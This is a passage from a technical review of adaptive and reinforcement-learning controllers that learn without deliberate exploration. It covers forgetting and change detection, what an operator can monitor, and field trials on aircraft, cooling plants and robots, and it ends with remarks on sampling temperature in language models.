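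One remedy is gradual forgetting, which gives older records less weight. If each record loses 1 per cent of its weight per step, the old stack has almost no influence after 1,000 steps. New records can replace the old ones if disturbances keep the plant moving and the effect of the input is known. But if that effect is unknown and the controller is fixed, ordinary operation never renews the records that separate the growth factor from the effect of the input, so forgetting can erase the only evidence the agent had. Directional forgetting preserves that evidence by reducing the weight of old data only in directions that new data cover, but it does so even after the evidence has become wrong.

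Purging has the opposite weakness. The learner replaces its old stack only with one that is about as rich, so it never runs out of data. But a plant at rest may not produce a rich replacement for months, and the learner keeps using the outdated stack until then. Kamalapurkar and colleagues mention two other triggers that their analysis allows: a statistical confidence check, and a singular-value threshold that falls over time so that the learner accepts a weaker stack after a long wait.

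Change detection addresses the delay. The agent compares its predictions with recent transitions and raises an alarm when the errors are too large to be noise. In the example where the growth factor rises to 1.4, random disturbances keep changing the gap. After about 140 steps, an estimate from recent records alone would differ from the stored value of 1.2 by three standard errors. This takes about 12 hours at five-minute steps and doesn't require exploratory actions.

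An alarm doesn't always identify what changed. Suppose the agent has settled on a gain of 0.794, and then scale in a heat exchanger halves the effect of the input. The gap now shrinks by 20 per cent per step instead of about 60. A rise in the growth factor from 1.2 to 1.6 would produce the same records. An engineer who finds scale in the exchanger can identify the cause, but the agent can't do so from its greedy data. Discarding the whole stack at the alarm would leave the agent with even less data, so holding the present controller, or returning to a trusted one, is safer until the new records are rich enough.

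### Changes that come back

Some changes are temporary, so a cooling plant controller that loses its summer records every winter has to relearn the same things each year. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem on simulated robots. In one test, a two-legged robot had to run as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. It lost a leg, got it back and later lost the other, with a change every million steps.

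The comparison included PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and CPO, which adds a safety constraint. A replay method mixed old and new records. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead penalized changes to the network weights that had mattered in earlier conditions. Coursey and colleagues' own Safe EWC also subtracted the cost of safety violations from the reward. The results for the running robot, averaged over five repetitions, were:

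| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Cost of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| Experience replay | 505 | 0.173 | 667 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |

Forgetting is the reward an agent loses when an old condition returns, as a share of the reward it had gained by learning that condition. Replay had the least forgetting but also by far the lowest reward. Coursey and colleagues attribute replay's low violation cost largely to slow learning, because a robot that runs poorly rarely exceeds a speed limit.

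Safe EWC gave the best balance here, though its violation cost varied widely between repetitions. It did much worse with a robot arm that had to close a faucet, push a button and close a drawer without tipping a coffee mug. It succeeded in only 14 per cent of attempts, compared with 89 per cent for PPO. Its violation cost was less than a quarter of PPO's, but an arm that rarely finishes its task has fewer chances to hit the mug. No method did well on performance, memory and safety across all the tests.

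A deployed greedy agent would face a harder problem than the agents in these experiments. Those agents explored, the experimenters told them when conditions changed, and the safety limits were soft, so an agent could break them and carry on.

### Limited memory and computing time

Memory is a smaller obstacle in many plants than the literature on replay suggests. A year of transitions from Luo and colleagues' cooling controller would be about 105,000 records, or roughly 95 megabytes. Memory limits matter more for small onboard computers, cameras and learners that must process every record at each update.

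Running averages can reduce the load, just as running sums can replace a stack in least squares. For Wang and colleagues' aircraft, which has four state variables and two inputs, the averages contain 80 numbers, however long the log is. But every record has equal weight, so if the plant changes after 100,000 records, new data will make up half of the average only after another 100,000.

Khalili Amirabadi, Jalaeian Farimani and Solaymani Fard (2026), in *Self-Organizing Dual-Buffer Adaptive Clustering Experience Replay (SODACER) for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the memory into a fast buffer and a slow buffer. The fast buffer holds up to 5,000 recent samples, so the agent can respond to new conditions. Older samples move to the slow buffer, which groups similar ones into at most 200 clusters. A sample that resembles no existing cluster starts a new one. The algorithm merges clusters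 that overlap and deletes those that have become very narrow. It also gives priority to keeping samples in which a barrier-function filter changed the action, since these usually come from near the safety limit.

The samples contain only states and actions, and the method calculates the rest from known dynamics. This saves memory but doesn't help an agent that has to learn the effect of its actions from the log. Clustering by similarity could even hurt such an agent. If the old controllers used the ratios −0.69, −0.70 and −0.71, merging their records would remove the small differences that made the stack full rank.

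The printed rule for narrowing clusters also seems to contain a mistake. Each update multiplies a cluster's width by at most 0.02/1.2, or about 0.017. A new cluster starts with a width of 0.02 and would shrink to at most about 0.0003, below the deletion threshold of 0.01. The slow buffer would then lose every cluster at its first update, so the experiments presumably used a different scaling.

Khalili Amirabadi and colleagues report that SODACER converges faster and uses samples more efficiently than random replay or an earlier clustering method. They tested it only in simulation, on a model of how human papillomavirus spreads through a population. The model has several control inputs and safety limits, but this test doesn't show how SODACER would perform under the noise and memory constraints of a working controller.

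### What an operator can monitor

| Assumption | What breaks | What to monitor online | Available repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random disturbances | Least-squares values stay biased, however long the log | Size of prediction errors; the matrix in the instrumental-variable equations | Instrumental variables, or fitting a model instead |
| Inputs in the log outweigh the disturbances | The controller may settle far from its reference model, or become unstable | Recorded input variation against an assumed noise bound | More varied records, or a less ambitious reference model |
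| Measured rates of change | Early errors stay in the stack | Error of the state estimator; richness of the second stack | Purging, integration over short intervals, or a discrete-time method |
| Fully measured state | Stored data and safety checks both contain estimation errors | Difference between predicted and measured outputs | A state estimator with an error bound and a wider safety margin |
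| Unlimited actuators | Some states become unrecoverable, and simple value features stop fitting | Requested input against applied input | A smaller safe set, richer features, and a log of applied inputs |
| Constant plant | The estimate stays at its old value | Errors on recent transitions, separately from the stack | Change detection, forgetting or purging, with a fallback controller |
| Enough memory and computing time | The agent loses rare or informative records | Smallest singular value before and after each deletion | Running averages, or selection by information instead of age |

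## What have trials on real systems shown?

Live trials are a useful check because a working machine combines sensor noise, wear, hidden states and weak actuators, which the theorems mostly treat one at a time. But a successful trial supports learning without exploratory actions only if the system kept learning in service and nobody added exploration. The starting data also matter, since an old log may contain the results of someone else's exploration. The baseline matters too, because almost any controller performs well compared with a badly tuned one.

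### Concurrent learning in flight

*Flight Test Validation of a Neural Network based Long Term Learning Adaptive Flight Controller*, by Chowdhary and Johnson, describes flights of the GTMax, a research helicopter based on the Yamaha RMAX. The helicopter's controller replayed stored data, called a history stack, alongside current data. A related journal article, *Theory and flight-Test validation of a concurrent-learning adaptive controller* (2011), reports that flight tests confirmed the expected improvements.

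These helicopter tests involved adaptive control parameters, not a learned value function. A neural network estimated how much the helicopter's real acceleration differed from what its simplified design model predicted, and the controller cancelled this difference. The network did not maximize a reward or compare policies.

In the first test, the helicopter repeated a short forward flight several times. With stored data, some of the network's weights approached constant values, and the error in sideways speed shrank from one repetition to the next. Chowdhary and Johnson call the improvement "modest but noticeable". They note that the manoeuvre was gentle and that engineers had already tuned the baseline controller extensively.

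The helicopter then flew ovals at about 15 metres per second. Its tracking error was much lower with stored data than when the same controller flew the same path without it. In the hardest test, a climb followed by a sharp reversal of direction, the error peaks were again lower with stored data. But the second attempt was only marginally better than the first, and the weights didn't clearly converge.

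The baseline is fair because it differed only in its use of stored data. But each comparison rests on a few repetitions, and for the harder manoeuvres Chowdhary and Johnson combine several errors into one number, a measure they call rudimentary. They don't mention any probing noise, but the test commands moved the helicopter vigorously, which supplied variation in the data.

### A value function learned in an aeroplane

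Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25 Class Aircraft*, tested a learned value function aboard a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet. In November 2022 and August 2023, a controller learned from scratch on the aircraft as it tried to make it pitch or roll at a commanded rate. The controller fitted a local linear model of the aircraft and used the model and measured penalties to estimate a quadratic value function. It then chose the change in the control surfaces that minimized the estimated penalty. The engineers reset everything it had learned after each trial.

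They also deliberately added exploration. For the first 20 to 25 seconds, a series of preset steps moved the control surfaces while the controller took in data without issuing commands. After that, they added a small sine wave to the controller's commands.

Five of the 21 trials failed. In two of them, the learner estimated the elevator's effect with the wrong sign, even after deliberate probing, so it began by moving the elevator the wrong way. Konatala and colleagues suspect that sensor noise and delays caused the error. The other three failures were in roll. In two, the preset steps tipped the aircraft away from level flight before the estimates had converged. The engineers then shortened the learning phase, and in the next roll trial the learner stopped updating its estimates too early.

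All five failures were among the ten trials in which the learner stopped updating its estimates after a set time. All 11 trials with continuous updates succeeded, including those with the landing gear down or the flaps extended. These results fit the idea that a deployed agent can correct its mistakes if it keeps learning. But the continuous trials came later, after the engineers had improved the test signals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of continued learning.

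The learned weights of the value function differed more between the normal configuration and fully extended flaps than between two trials in the normal configuration. This suggests the learner was responding to the aircraft and not just to noise, although there was only one trial with full flaps. The trials show that a value function can be learned in flight within about a minute. They do not show that the result is better than a conventional controller, because the paper reports no other controller flying the same task.

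### Cooling

The trials of Luo and colleagues lasted much longer and had a stronger baseline. For three months, their learning controller and a rule-based one from the equipment maker Trane ran each plant on alternate days. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learning controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and kept to the comfort and equipment limits about as well as Trane's. Engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the trials, so the saving compared with an average plant might have been larger.

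The team retrained the controller's networks every day while it was in service. But the controller also explored deliberately, and the resulting data eventually replaced the uniform old log in training. A three-month trial in which the controller ran on alternate days supplied about 13,000 of these exploratory records.

It is less clear how much of the saving came from learning in service. At one site the saving grew during the trial, but Luo and colleagues give three possible reasons: more data, software fixes and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. They didn't have time to test the parts of the system separately, and some parts were not learned. Hand-written rules decided how many chillers ran, because a chiller had to stay on or off for at least two hours and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead.

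The networks learned from measured energy use over that period rather than from their own estimates of later values, partly because off-policy updates are known to cause problems with stored data. The trial therefore supports daily retraining with exploration, but it doesn't test learning from replayed transitions through the Bellman equation.

One of the team's methods, testing models against expert knowledge, would still be useful to an operator who forbids exploration. Experts listed a few dozen effects that a sound model should reproduce. In mild weather, for example, two chillers use more energy than one when the building needs about 700 kilowatts of cooling, but less when it needs about 2,800. Early models failed such tests, so the team chose inputs that let the models pass, even when this made predictions on recorded data worse. The combined test score became the main criterion for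 deploying a model. Such tests can reveal that an effect is obscured in the logged data, but only if someone already knows about the effect.

Google's data centres are the best-known example of learned cooling, but less of the relevant detail about them is public. According to DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, the two companies developed a system in 2016 that recommended settings to human operators, and later let its successor control the cooling directly. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the earlier system saved around 40 per cent of cooling energy. A reposted press report, MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool*, adds that the autonomous system's improvement rose from 12 to around 30 per cent over nine months. The rise may be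 due to more data, or to the other causes that Luo and colleagues list for their own plant.

Researchers also disagree about whether Google's system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as confirmed reinforcement learning unless a public first-hand source shows that it was not predictive control, which plans with a model. Luo and colleagues, most of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call it reinforcement learning and say that their own algorithm is similar. If the similarity extends to how the algorithm picks actions, Google's system explored too. The survey counts the two building trials, but as field experiments, not a lasting, widespread rollout.

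More recent work has not filled the gap. Zhan and colleagues' 2025 controller learned from historical logs, so its savings are evidence for offline learning. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* finds that studies rarely connect a model's prediction accuracy to actual energy savings. Lazic and colleagues' three-hour greedy run is still the cooling trial closest to a ban on exploration, and it produced the most costly of their three controllers.

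### Robots

Training on a real robot differs from training in simulation and then installing the result. Haughn and Inman (2022), in *Autonomous Learning in a Pseudo-Episodic Physical Environment*, mention a helicopter controller from 2003 and a quadrotor that could recover from an upside-down start. Engineers trained both controllers on a model or in a simulator, not on the aircraft itself.

Haughn and Inman trained an agent on real hardware to move a propeller-driven sled to a target position on an air track. They used a simulator to choose settings, but the agent started on the real track without any learned values. During training episodes, it took a random action about 10 per cent of the time. Between episodes, it took only random actions for half an episode's length, so that the next episode would begin from a new position. In total, about 40 per cent of its actions were random. If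 the sled came within 5 centimetres of the end of the track and was not moving back fast enough, a fixed rule pushed it towards the centre.

Haughn and Inman used episodes of random actions, when the agent would otherwise not have been learning, to replay stored transitions or to learn from the random actions. They report that these extra updates made learning faster and more consistent. The agent still explored, and replay helped it learn more from doing so.

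The sled experiment also shows how a greedy rule can cause exploration. All the value estimates started at zero, but every reward was negative unless the sled was exactly on target. Any action the agent tried therefore turned out worse than expected, which made the untried actions look better. Even a fully greedy agent would try one action after another if it started with such optimistic estimates, so an operator who bans exploratory actions would also have to check the initial estimates.

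*Deep Policy Gradient Methods Without Batch Updates, Target Networks, or Replay Buffers* (2024) presents Action Value Gradient, a method that learns from each transition once and then discards it, so that it can run on a robot's small onboard computer. The paper reports successful learning on a robot arm and a mobile robot. The robots still explored, because the method draws every action at random from its policy and gives the agent a bonus for keeping that policy random. Both robot studies are learning experiments, and neither shows a robot improving during its normal work.

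| System | Learned in service? | Exploration | Starting data | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTMax helicopter | Yes, but not a value function | No probing noise mentioned; vigorous test commands | Records stored in flight | Same controller without stored data |
| Cessna Citation | Yes, within each trial | Preset steps and a sine wave | None | None |
| Two building cooling plants | Yes, retrained daily | Deliberate, within limits | Under a year of uniform logs, later dropped | Tuned rules on alternate days |
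| Air sled | Yes, in a laboratory | About 40 per cent random actions | None | Learning without the extra updates |
| Robot arm and mobile robot | Yes, in experiments | Every action random | No stored history | Not a test of stored data |

### Online services and language models

None of these trials involved a recommendation, health or language-model product, so they don't show whether the approach works for such services. The same four questions apply, but the answers can be harder to find. Differences between users give a recommender's data some variation, but if the recommender always shows its top-ranked item, it collects no data on items it ranks low for everyone. Medical records contain more varied decisions, but they may omit a doctor's reasons for choosing a treatment. A treatment can then look harmful because the sickest patients received it.

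It can also be unclear whether a product learns while people use it. A developer might collect conversations for months, train a new version on them and then release it. Each version does not change during use, and the learning happens between releases, as with a cooling controller that engineers retrain once a season.

Language models usually produce text by random sampling, which already acts as exploration. The sampling isn't intended to gain information, but the system sometimes gives a response other than the most probable one, and the usage records then include people's reactions to it. The theory of greedy preference learning depends on this same randomness. If a product improves by learning from such records, that is not evidence that an agent can learn from its top choices alone.

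The amount of exploration depends on a setting called the temperature. Suppose a model has two possible next words, with probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, it picks the less likely word about once in 82 times. At 0.2, it does so about once in 59,000 times, and at zero it never does. Millions of conversations collected from a product that runs at a low temperature can therefore contain little information about the alternatives.

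To test whether usage records are enough without exploration, a developer would have to give one group of users only the model's most probable responses and another group sampled responses. The developer would then retrain a separate copy of the model on each group's feedback and compare the two copies on the same prompts.
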